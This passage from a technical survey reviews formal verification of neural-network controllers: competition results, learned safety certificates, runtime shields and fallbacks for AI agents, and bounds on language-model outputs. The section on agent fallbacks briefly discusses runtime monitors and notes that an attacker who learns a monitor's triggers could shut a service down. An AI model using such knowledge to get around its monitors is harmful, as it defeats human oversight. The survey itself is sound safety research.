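| Pendulum with faults (2020) | 3 × 64 | 7 | up to 225,000 | about 50 | 0 for some start regions |
| Cart-pole with faults (2020) | 3 × 64 | 7 | up to 75,000 | about 30 | near 0 for many start regions |
| Bouncing ball, narrow start (2022) | 2 × 32 | 20 | 411–484 | 1–2 | 0 |
| Bouncing ball, wide start (2022) | 2 × 32 | 20 | 6,273–23,337 | 30–111 | 0–63% |
| Car following (2022) | 2 × 64 | 7 | 3,063–24,184 | 29–176 | 3.1–62% |
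| Pendulum (2022) | 2 × 64 | 6 | 14,726–16,695 | 69–71 | 5.7% |

In the cart-pole problem, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. In the bouncing ball problem, it hits a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing. All the experiments ran on an ordinary four-core computer. In 2022, the horizons were typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check in three hours.

The ranges in the last column come from different settings of the verifier. For the ball with the wide start, the verifier gave a bound of 63 percent with rectangular regions and proved that the same policy never fails with octagonal ones. The settings were otherwise the same, and each run took about half an hour.

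The shape of the regions a verifier uses to enclose possible states matters because of what Manganaris and colleagues call the wrapping effect. If a square set of states turns by 45 degrees at each step without growing, an upright rectangle has to be √2 times as wide as the original square to enclose the tilted one. If the verifier then turns this larger square and encloses it again at each step, the width doubles every two steps and is 32 times too large after ten. Regions with diagonal sides can fit the tilted square exactly, so they add no error.

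The car-following result shows how little a proof over a short horizon can guarantee. The problem uses the speeds from the motorway example, and its start states include a gap of 3 metres with the follower at 32 metres per second. From that state, a crash is certain within about 0.84 seconds even under full braking. Yet the best bound puts the probability of a crash within seven steps at no more than 3.1 percent. Both can be true only if seven steps last less than about 0.84 seconds, in which case the proof would be valid even though a crash from that state is certain moments after the seventh step.

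Bacci and Parker trained their 2020 controllers in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so the seven-step proofs cover less than 1 percent of a full-length episode.

### Why steps and variables cost so much

Small overestimates build up over a run. Suppose a policy fails with probability 2 percent at each step, but the verifier can only prove that the probability is at most 5 percent. Over ten steps, the true failure probability is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent, while the bound is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Over fifty steps, the figures are 64 and 92 percent, and the bound is almost useless. Finer regions would tighten the bound, but the verifier would have to analyse more of them at every step.

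The number of variables is a bigger problem. If a verifier divides each state variable into 100 intervals, a system with 4 variables has 100⁴ = 10⁸ cells and a system with 12 has 10²⁴. A computer that handled a billion cells per second would finish the first in a tenth of a second and the second in about 30 million years. Bacci and Parker avoid some of this computation by building only the regions that the policy can reach and splitting them only where its behaviour varies. This helps a lot when the policy keeps the system in a small part of its state space, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth.

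Manganaris and colleagues report that methods based on discrete abstractions have attracted less attention than others for this reason, even though they can handle the widest range of requirements. The same growth affects Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats disturbances as an opponent in a game and traditionally solves for the safe states on a grid. Researchers have begun to replace the grid with a neural network that approximates the solution. This method can handle more variables, but the approximation must then be verified.

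### Following a single set

Set-based reachability avoids the grid. The verifier starts with one set of states and uses bound propagation to enclose all the actions the network could take there. It then encloses every state the system could pass through before the controller acts again. If that set contains no unsafe states, the verifier repeats the process from the new set. The computation needed for one step can grow quite slowly with the number of variables, because the verifier follows one set instead of 10²⁴ cells.

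The main difficulty is keeping track of how the action depends on the state. Take a system with one variable x, between −1 and 1, and a controller that moves it halfway to zero at each step:

next x = x + u, with u = −x/2.

The state's true range halves at every step. But a verifier that bounds u separately uses only the fact that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001, so its bounds can't show that the controller is stabilising.

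Better tools represent the action as a formula in x plus a small error. If the error is at most 0.01 per step, the range in this example shrinks to ±0.02 and stays there however long the run, because the controller corrects old errors as fast as new ones appear. A long horizon is not always a problem. If the set falls entirely inside one from an earlier step, the same reasoning applies to every later step, and the proof holds for all time. But if the system, or the verifier's approximation of it, stretches the set by 2 percent per step, the set grows to 2.7 times its original width after 50 steps and 20,000 times after 500.

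### ARCH-COMP 2026

The best public evidence on closed loops comes from an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition. Four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach (which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops), JuliaReach and immrax. The 12 benchmarks were the same as the year before. The largest systems have 12 state variables, and the controllers have at most five hidden layers with tens to hundreds of neurons each.

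The report describes only the spacecraft docking and navigation controllers as trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the others were trained to imitate an existing controller. A verifier works the same way on both kinds, so the results are still relevant.

These are the results on some of the more informative benchmarks:

| System | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
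|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |
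| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller start set | undecided | no result |

The difficulty of a proof doesn't depend only on the number of variables. The verification tool CORA proved in 33 seconds that a quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there, although a grid for this system would need 10²⁴ cells. But it could not settle the docking problem, which has only 4 variables.

The size of the start set explains part of this. The quadrotor starts level and without rotation, so six of its twelve variables have a single starting value. The other six, its position and velocity, vary by 0.4 in each direction. CROWN-Reach had to split this set into 1,024 pieces, and its proof took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each of the six ranges was a hundred times narrower, and that proof took about 10 seconds. Covering the original start set with pieces that small would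 take 100⁶ (a trillion) proofs and about 300,000 years on the same machine. So the exponential growth returns when a tool has to split the start set finely.

Cart-pole seems hard to verify because it involves so many steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the estimates too loose. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each of the four start ranges to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves 2.6 percent of the original volume.

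For docking, Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. The spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. The margin is also thin. The fastest start states have a speed of 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the nearest start position is 0.403, so a verifier that overestimates the speed there by 2 percent can't complete the proof. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was half as wide. The thin margin is only part of the explanation, though, because CORA's reachable set also grew out of control while the simulated runs looked stable.

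The navigation benchmark was designed to isolate the effect of training. Two networks of the same size steer the same simulated robot around the same obstacle. The standard network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the robust network was trained on whole sets of states so that its actions change less when the state is slightly uncertain. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard network, about 180 times as long as the 2.3 seconds it took for the robust one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. The reported proofs from JuliaReach and immrax cover only the robust network.

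Tools can also find real faults. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took less than seven seconds to show that the controller for the airplane, the other system with 12 variables, breaks its requirement. The double pendulum controller labelled "more robust" also failed, though it had to meet a stricter requirement than the less robust one.

One benchmark is a closed-loop problem related to ACAS Xu, in which nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot may respond with any of several accelerations, and the requirement should hold for all of them over ten seconds. The verification tools simplified this by always choosing either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. They proved safety for two of the four initial climb rates with the middle choice, and for only one with the closest-approach choice. The closest-approach result is still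 weaker than a proof for all the allowed accelerations, because the worst acceleration now is not necessarily the worst over ten seconds, since a milder response might lead the networks to give worse advice later.

Small differences in the model can reverse a verification result. The other three tools assume that the controller updates its action at fixed intervals, and they proved the single pendulum controller correct. The immrax tool assumes that the controller updates continuously, and it found that the same controller fails. Its results for another benchmark, attitude control, are inconsistent, because the table lists the property as false but the text describes it as verified. A developer relying on such a proof would need to know exactly when the real controller updates its action.

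Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved problems essentially unchanged from 2025. The biggest improvement was in JuliaReach's speed, after its developers reworked the underlying software. Its double pendulum proof, for example, took 14 minutes instead of 40.

### Memory, cameras and other agents

All of these controllers receive the full state of a system and keep no memory of it after acting. Many useful policies need memory, such as one for a robot that can sense only part of its surroundings and has to use earlier observations. A recurrent neural network provides this memory by carrying a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. The verifier then has to determine which hidden states can occur. Setting a separate range for each number includes many combinations that no sequence of events would produce, and the policy may behave badly in those and still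 be safe in practice.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) measured this effect on robots that navigate small grids. On a 4 × 4 grid, policies with 4 hidden numbers chose a forbidden action in about 1.4 percent of feasible hidden states, and in 24 percent when the researchers sampled all hidden states, feasible or not.

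They also proved that computing the exact share of feasible hidden states that lead to a violation is #P-hard. Such problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one, and are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. A baseline that used bounds took under four minutes with 4 hidden numbers and over 17 minutes with 8. With 12, on a 16 × 16 grid, it did not finish in 45 minutes. Recurrent networks in practical use often have hundreds of hidden numbers.

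Their own method takes a fraction of a second and scales to 32 hidden numbers, but it estimates the violation rate from samples. The true rate is typically within about 1 percentage point of the estimate, with 99 percent confidence. The method also relies on a second neural network, which learns from states that came up in training, to judge which hidden states are feasible. The estimate could be useful evidence about a policy, but it can't rule out a rare failure.

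To verify a camera-based controller together with its surroundings, the verifier needs to know which images each state of the world could produce. A formula for that would have to cover lighting, weather and every object in view. Manganaris and colleagues describe an early proof about a simulated drone that steers by lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Lidar is much easier to model than a camera, but the proof still needed a custom model of the system and linear dynamics. Proofs about image networks alone don't solve this problem. The MetaRoom proofs cover such a tiny range of camera positions that a moving robot would leave it almost immediately.

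The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million combinations at every step. Marzari and Marchesini avoid this by checking each agent separately and reporting the worst result. For a task in which two robots push a box together, they estimated violation rates of between 1 and 2 percent. But two robots can collide by entering the same empty doorway, even if each choice was reasonable given what that robot's sensors detected. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when separate checks are enough to guarantee a team's safety. Another approach is to prove that each agent meets a stated guarantee as long as the others meet theirs. According to Manganaris and colleagues, nobody has yet applied this at the scale real robots would require.

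Transformer policies worsen the memory problem because their actions can depend on a history of any length. Marzari and colleagues treat verifying them as an open problem, and no ARCH-COMP benchmark includes one.

### Network or environment?

The computation needed for a closed-loop proof is roughly the number of sets of states the verifier has to analyse multiplied by the computation needed to bound the network's output on each. The number of sets depends mostly on the environment, the requirement and the length of the run. The network determines the computation per set, but it also affects the number of sets, since the verifier has to split sets more often when the policy's actions change abruptly between similar states.

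The navigation results are the clearest evidence that the network affects how hard verification is, because only the network differs between the two cases. They also suggest that developers can remove some of the difficulty by training networks to be easier to verify. This would help little with docking, because some start states only just meet the requirement, even with a perfectly smooth controller. Two other difficulties come from the environment. The number of cells and pieces grows with each extra variable, and the proof needs equations that describe the environment.

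At present, the environment seems to limit these proofs more than the size of the network does. The docking controller has two layers of 256 neurons and about 68,000 parameters, while VNN-COMP includes proofs, though narrow ones, about a network roughly 2,000 times as large. A better network verifier would make each step faster and its bounds tighter, but it wouldn't supply missing equations for the environment, and covering a larger set of starting states would still take more work.

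ARIA's original workflow for guaranteed safe AI called for a proof about a controller in an electricity grid. Even a grid with 100 connection points has about 200 variables, because nearly every point has a voltage and a phase angle. The largest system in ARCH-COMP has 12 variables. A grid controller does have an advantage, since engineers have good equations for grids and may be able to divide the system into regions and verify each one. For a general-purpose AI agent, the lack of such equations for its surroundings is an obstacle even before the number of variables.

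Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification an open challenge. ARCH-COMP partly fills this gap, but its problems differ in several ways at once, so comparing them rarely reveals what makes a proof hard. A line of self-driving cars would make a better test, because each extra car adds the same few variables. Researchers could train controllers for lines of two, four, eight and sixteen cars, using the same training method and network size, and measure how long the proofs take. They could then keep the number of cars fixed and double the network's width, and after that double the number of steps.

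Every proof in the series would need to cover the same share of the normal operating range, since shrinking the set of starting states is the easiest way to make a hard problem look solved. If the time needed for a proof roughly doubled whenever the number of cars or steps doubled, larger worlds would mainly require more computing power. If each extra car multiplied the time by ten, going from two cars to sixteen would multiply it by 10¹⁴, and faster chips would make little difference.

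## Can learned certificates and runtime checks avoid the limits?

The closed-loop verifiers in ARCH-COMP follow a system step by step, so longer runs take more computation and often give looser bounds. A certificate avoids this because it is a function of the state whose value changes in a way that proves a property for runs of any length. Ammann's plan for neural controllers depends on AI to learn certificates that are easier to check than to find.

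The controller from earlier moves x halfway to zero at each step. If V(x) = x², one step reduces V from x² to x²/4, unless x is already zero. The same argument applies at every later step, so one line of algebra shows that x shrinks towards zero for ever.

### Three kinds of certificate

V is a Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at a chosen resting point. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, state the conditions for a system whose state x changes continuously at rate f(x) and whose resting point is 0:

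V(0) = 0, and for every other x in the region, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0.

The last expression is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. V decreases like the energy of a machine that friction brings to a stop. The conditions guarantee this decrease whenever the system starts in a set of states it cannot leave, such as all states where V is below a certain level.

A barrier function proves that a system stays out of unsafe states, whether or not the system settles. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires a function B that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every start state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. For the system to get from a start state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules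 out.

The two cars on the motorway provide an example. Let g be the gap in metres and v the speed at which the follower is closing it, and suppose that the follower can brake at 1 metre per second each second. Let

B(g, v) = v²/1.6 − g.

A crash means that g is below zero, which makes B positive. Under full braking, v²/1.6 falls at a rate of 1.25v while −g rises at a rate of v, so B falls at a rate of v/4 while the follower is faster. Once the speeds match, the follower can hold its speed. A follower that starts with B below zero and brakes fully whenever B reaches zero therefore never crashes. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second, this requires a gap of 10 metres, 2 more than the physical minimum.

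For systems that behave randomly, researchers use supermartingale certificates. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), the certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 in every start state and at least λ in every unsafe state, and decreases on average at each step until the system reaches its target. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/λ.

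For safety alone, it is enough that V never rises on average. Suppose V starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state. Let p be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps, and freeze the system if it gets there. After n steps the expected value of V is still at most 1. The unsafe runs contribute at least 1,000p to it and the other runs can't contribute less than zero, so

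1,000p ≤ 1, and p is at most 0.1 percent.

The bound no longer depends on the number of steps, so it holds however long the system runs. Similarly, a gambler who brings £1 to a fair casino and can't borrow has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching £1,000.

### Finding a certificate and checking it

Abate and colleagues use a two-variable system to illustrate the usual way to learn a certificate. In this system, x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y. The researchers wanted to prove that the system settles at zero from any starting point within a circle of radius 100.

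1. Sample random states in the circle.
2. Train a small network V until it meets the Lyapunov conditions at all the samples.
3. Ask an SMT solver to find a state anywhere in the circle that breaks a condition.
4. If it finds one, add that state and some random neighbours to the samples and retrain. If it proves that there are none, V is a certificate.

The solver found counterexamples to the first two networks, and the third passed. In general the loop may never finish.

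Researchers have since made the loop much faster. In *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) turned it into a tool that can also design controllers. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the controller and its Lyapunov function together, look for counterexamples with a gradient search that takes little compute, and leave the proof to an extended version of α,β-CROWN. On the systems they could verify, this verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than the SMT solver dReal. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compute bounds over whole sets of states during training, so the training error reaches zero only when the network is a valid certificate, and no separate check is needed.

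Still, checking a certificate is harder than checking a formal proof, because a certificate's conditions apply to every state in a region, while a proof checker only has to go through a list of steps. Checking those conditions is a verification problem like φ₃ that includes the certificate, the controller and the environment. On one of the four systems that Abate and colleagues tested, checking took 33.11 seconds out of a total of 33.27 seconds. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

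The environment model can also be an approximation. VNN-COMP 2026 included a Lyapunov benchmark for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which makes the problem easier for verifiers. A proof on this benchmark covers only the approximation, so applying it to the original equations would still require a bound on the approximation error.

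The best evidence that learned certificates can beat older methods comes from chip design. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA helped fund, tests whether digital circuits meet requirements over unlimited time. One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills and empties. To prove that it will always become full again, the researchers train a network whose output falls by at least one at every clock tick while the buffer isn't full. The output can't fall for ever, so the buffer must eventually fill. The network is used only in the proof and never runs on the chip. The researchers convert it to whole-number arithmetic before checking it, so rounding can't invalidate the result.

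The method solved 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each, using neural networks with hidden layers of just 8 and 5 neurons. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the best academic tool solved 117. But the method failed on all ten tasks about a video controller because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved them all.

Training the certificate was faster than checking it on 97 percent of the tasks, and at least ten times faster on 46 percent. The method did well because checking one clock tick with a certificate is often easier than analysing every possible run without one.

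### Beyond a dozen state variables

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) covers a quadrotor with ten state variables. The certificate is a distance measure under which any two runs of the system move closer together. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) reaches 13,659 variables, but only for systems with a special structure.

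| Work | State variables | Time | Structure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues, 2020 | 2–3 | 0.3–33 s | None |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2026 | 2–9 | 0.5–19 s | None |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | Under 10 min | None |
| Alavi and colleagues, 2026: population model | 100 | 10 s | Monotone |
| Alavi and colleagues, 2026: ribosome model | 500 | 62 min | Monotone |
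| Alavi and colleagues, 2026: ribosome model | 1,000 | 3.9 hours | Monotone |
| Alavi and colleagues, 2026: oscillator network | 13,659 | 13 min | Monotone |

Difficulty depends on the equations as well as the number of variables. Kranzlmüller and colleagues needed about 1 second for their nine-variable system but 19 seconds for a two-variable system with more awkward equations. The networks are also tiny. Theirs have at most ten neurons per layer, and the controller for the six-variable quadrotor in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) has two layers of eight neurons.

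None of these papers reports a formally checked certificate for more than ten variables without special structure. The quadrotor method shows why progress may be slow. To verify a box of states, it checks 2ⁿ corner cases for n variables. A GPU can easily handle the 1,024 cases for ten variables, but forty variables would require about a trillion. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also states that the computation needed for its branch-and-bound check grows rapidly with the number of variables and can become intractable. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes work that instead estimates a certificate's reliability statistically from the training samples. This approach scales better but can't rule out a rare failure.

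Alavi and colleagues avoid checking every corner of a box by assuming that the system is monotone: raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. Many traffic models are monotone, since extra cars on one stretch of road never reduce the number elsewhere. If danger means exceeding a limit, and the certificate also rises with every variable, then the highest corner of a box is always the worst. Checking the highest and lowest corners is then enough, whether the box has two dimensions or 13,659.

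This does change how computation time grows with model size. Doubling the ribosome model from 500 to 1,000 variables made the computation take 3.8 times as long, which is roughly quadratic growth. The oscillator result is also encouraging for ARIA's original plan to verify a grid controller, because its network has the layout of a large power grid. But the model includes only one angle per connection point and leaves out voltages.

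The number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes stays fixed. A traffic model with two variables needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate had to hold from one step to the next. The 1,000-variable version avoided needing so many boxes by using a certificate that covered up to 50,000 steps ahead. All the systems that Alavi and colleagues tested were monotone. They point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but such embeddings typically track an upper and a lower limit for each variable, so they can produce the same loose bounds as interval methods.

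Their comparison with Fossil 2.0 is also less informative than it seems. Fossil 2.0 failed on the population model with only three variables, even after 12 hours, but in tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, Fossil took less than two seconds on a nine-variable system.

Another way to scale to large systems is to certify their parts separately. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) relies on a small-gain condition, which limits how strongly the parts can disturb each other. Suppose two linked machines have certificates V₁ and V₂, and each certificate's value falls whenever it is more than half the other's. The larger value is then always falling, so both machines settle. If each value fell only when it was more than twice the other, two equal values could both rise and the argument would fail.

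*Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (2024) used this approach to verify a system with 20 variables and outperformed solvers that treat such systems as a whole. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) and *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reuse certificates in other networks built from the same parts. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) needs to check only one of several parts that play equivalent roles, so the work might barely grow as a line of identical self-driving cars gets longer.

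Žikelić and colleagues instead divide a task into stages. In their test, a robot crosses a three-by-three grid of rooms while random noise pushes it around. A policy trained for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and they could not verify it. Their algorithm learned a policy and a certificate for each move between rooms and found a verified three-leg route. But the proven chances of success for single legs included 57.7, 72.3 and 75.1 percent. These bounds multiply, so three legs at 72 percent each would guarantee only a 37 percent chance of completing the route. With the staged policies, the simulated robot never touched a wall, so the true chance is probably much higher. Certificates can in theory guarantee 99.9 percent, but these fell far short even though the task had only two state variables.

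Certificates can't make every system easy to verify. Checking hardware designs against such requirements is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. If every true property had a short certificate that was quick to check, NP would equal PSPACE, which most computer scientists doubt. The practical value of certificates therefore depends on whether the systems people build are easier to verify than the worst case.

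A robot arm would be a good test, because its joints affect each other strongly and it isn't monotone. Each joint adds two variables, an angle and a speed. Researchers could train controllers and certificates for arms with 2, 4, 8 and 16 joints, cover the same share of the operating range each time, and measure the total time for training and checking. If 16 joints took about four times as long as 8, as with the ribosome model, certificates would have changed how the time grows with size for an ordinary machine. If they took 65,000 times as long, as the corner cases would suggest, certificates would only have raised the size at which verification becomes impractical.

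### Shields and backup controllers

Engineers can check a policy's actions while it runs instead of proving that the policy is safe. Suppose the follower on the motorway is 10.5 metres behind and closing at 4 metres per second, so B is −0.5. Its policy selects maximum acceleration for the next tenth of a second. A small program calculates that this would raise B to 0.4, and brakes instead, which lowers B to −0.6. A program that blocks or replaces actions at runtime is called a shield. The safety proof does not depend on how the policy works, so the policy could have a trillion parameters or change every day.

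The same idea works with a complete backup controller, as in ARIA's plan for an electricity grid. A monitor hands control to the backup when the system nears the edge of the region from which the backup can recover. The proof has to show that the backup is safe throughout that region and that the monitor always switches in time.

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the road is wet and the follower can brake only half as hard, it needs 16 metres to lose 4 metres per second, but the shield lets the gap shrink to 10 metres. If sensor readings arrive half a second late, the follower closes another 2 metres, which uses up the whole safety margin. The calculation also assumes that the front car holds its speed. Allowing for it to brake would require a longer gap, so the shield would interrupt the policy more often.

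Shields also become harder to build as the number of state variables grows. In a world with finitely many states, a standard method starts with every state that isn't a failure, removes any state where every action might lead out of the set, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. The shield then allows only actions that are sure to stay inside the remaining set. With 12 variables, this method has to handle the same 10²⁴ cells as a grid-based proof. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete problems. In a continuous world, the shield needs something like a barrier function, which someone has to find and check. The difficulty of building a shield therefore depends on the environment rather than the size of the policy network, and the environment already seems to be the tighter limit.

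### A safe fallback for an AI agent

The car's shield works because braking is safe when there is enough room. The safe fallback is less obvious for an AI agent that edits databases, sends emails and makes payments. The simplest option is to stop and ask a person. Dalrymple's specification for the grid comes close to treating inaction as safe, because it counts only harm to people who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

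Refusing to act is reasonable before an agent starts work, but less so halfway through. Suppose an agent is moving patient records to a new hospital database. If it refuses at the outset, the hospital still has its old system. But if it stops after deleting some old records and before the new ones are usable, doctors may be unable to see a patient's allergies.

Software engineers can address this problem by returning a system to its last saved state, a fallback that people can specify precisely and verify. A database can group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do, and a sandbox can save copies of its files and restore them later. A shield could then allow only actions that leave this fallback available, and require human approval for the rest.

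The fallback doesn't cover other people's computers or the physical world. Nobody can reliably undo an email that someone has read, a payment to a stranger or a leak of private data. Holding outgoing messages for an hour would give a monitor more time to check them, but the delay would only be practical for work that can wait.

Refusing to act is most dangerous when people depend on the agent from minute to minute. If an agent that dispatches ambulances stops, someone has to take over its calls immediately, and staff who have relied on it for years may be out of practice. An attacker who learns what triggers the monitor could also shut the service down. The dispatch agent would need a backup that can do the essential part of the job and always has an up-to-date list of calls and vehicles. This could be a simple verified program that sends the nearest free ambulance.

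## What can be proved or bounded about language models?

Shields and fallbacks limit the damage an AI agent can do, but they do not constrain what the language model inside it will write. Proving guarantees about the model itself involves the usual difficulties of neural network verification and several specific to language.

### Why language models are hard to verify

A language model splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads then let each token draw information from earlier tokens and from itself. A head gives each of these tokens j a score sⱼ by multiplying numbers from the current token, called the query, by numbers from token j, called its key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average

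Σ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = e^sⱼ / Σ e^sₗ,

where vⱼ is the information that token j offers.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that bounds on attention are loose because queries are multiplied by keys, not because of softmax, which researchers often blame. For example, suppose a token's score with itself is x times x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The score is then between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated gets −1 to 1. When the query can vary, finding the worst case for one attention head is NP-hard even with only two tokens. It becomes easy if the query is fixed, or if an attacker can only swap tokens for others on a given list.

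*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It presents a fast way to compute the tightest possible bounds on softmax when the verifier knows only a separate range for each score. On small image classifiers that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, this method raised the share of images that could be proved robust from 20 to 78 percent. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. On artificial attention problems, the method succeeded in 18 percent of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7 percent with 16 and none with 32 or more. Better bounds will have to track how the scores change together.

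Layer normalisation also makes useful bounds hard to prove. It rescales each token's numbers so that their average square is 1. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 768 numbers per token, so each rescaled number must lie within ±√767, or about ±28. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this fact to stop bounds from growing without limit. But a typical value is about 1, so a range of ±28 is too wide to prove much.

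Text is also discrete, so it has no equivalent of making an image slightly brighter. One alternative is to count edits, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) presents the first method for training text classifiers whose scores change by a limited amount per edit. However, the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg takes one edit, while a harmless paraphrase can take dozens.

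The number of possible substitutions grows quickly with the number of tokens changed. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 5 million ways to change one token in a 100-token prompt and about 12 trillion ways to change two.

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible answers of 32 tokens.

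Nobody has a complete formal definition of harmful text, so researchers use a program that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable. Any guarantee depends on those labels.

### The largest transformer proofs

The transformers in VNN-COMP had at most 76,000 parameters. The largest model for which *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a whole-network result is GPT-2 small, with 124 million. In 45 of 50 cases, the paper certified that small changes to a text's embeddings would not change the most likely next token, when considering only the top 20 tokens as possible replacements. When considering the whole vocabulary, it certified this in 20 of 50 cases.

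By the researchers' calibration, these sets of inputs extend only 3 to 7 percent of the way to the nearest different token, so the original is the only text in each set. The result doesn't cover any reworded prompts. It is also not a proof, because it relies on an error estimate from samples.

The results for the first layer need no such estimate. The method proved in 70 percent of tests that a head would keep giving the most weight to the same token. A search for counterexamples showed that the true figure was at most 73 percent, so the method came within 3 percentage points of it. In the second layer, the method certified 48 percent of tests, and the search showed that the true figure was at most 78 percent. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the only reported results are for attention in the second layer, where the method certified 41 percent of tests and took about 45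 minutes per sample.

Even these narrow results can correct claims about how a model works. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. Under the smallest changes tested, one head could be proved to keep its focus in all 60 sentences, and the other in only one.

Ataei's method bounds single attention heads, and its error shrinks faster than an interval bound's as the input set gets smaller. Halving the size of the set roughly halves both how far the output can move and the interval bound's error, so the interval bound gets no tighter in relative terms. The error of Ataei's bound falls to about a quarter. On GPT-2 small, with the query fixed, Ataei's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from CROWN, the bound propagation method behind α,β-CROWN. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, and Ataei has not yet combined the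 bounds into one for the whole network.

Another approach is to train a model that is easy to bound. A network has a Lipschitz bound of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10. It predicted the next token correctly 21 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The network may be far less sensitive than that, but a bound this large guarantees nothing useful.

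### Every answer to one prompt

Verifiers can handle much larger models if they fix the prompt and examine the possible answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) starts with an empty answer and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer by every possible next token. A checking program labels each finished answer acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose at some stage acceptable answers account for 60 percent of the probability, unacceptable ones for 10 percent and unfinished ones for 30 percent. The chance of an acceptable answer is then between 60 and 90 percent. These bounds are certain at every stage, and more computation narrows them.

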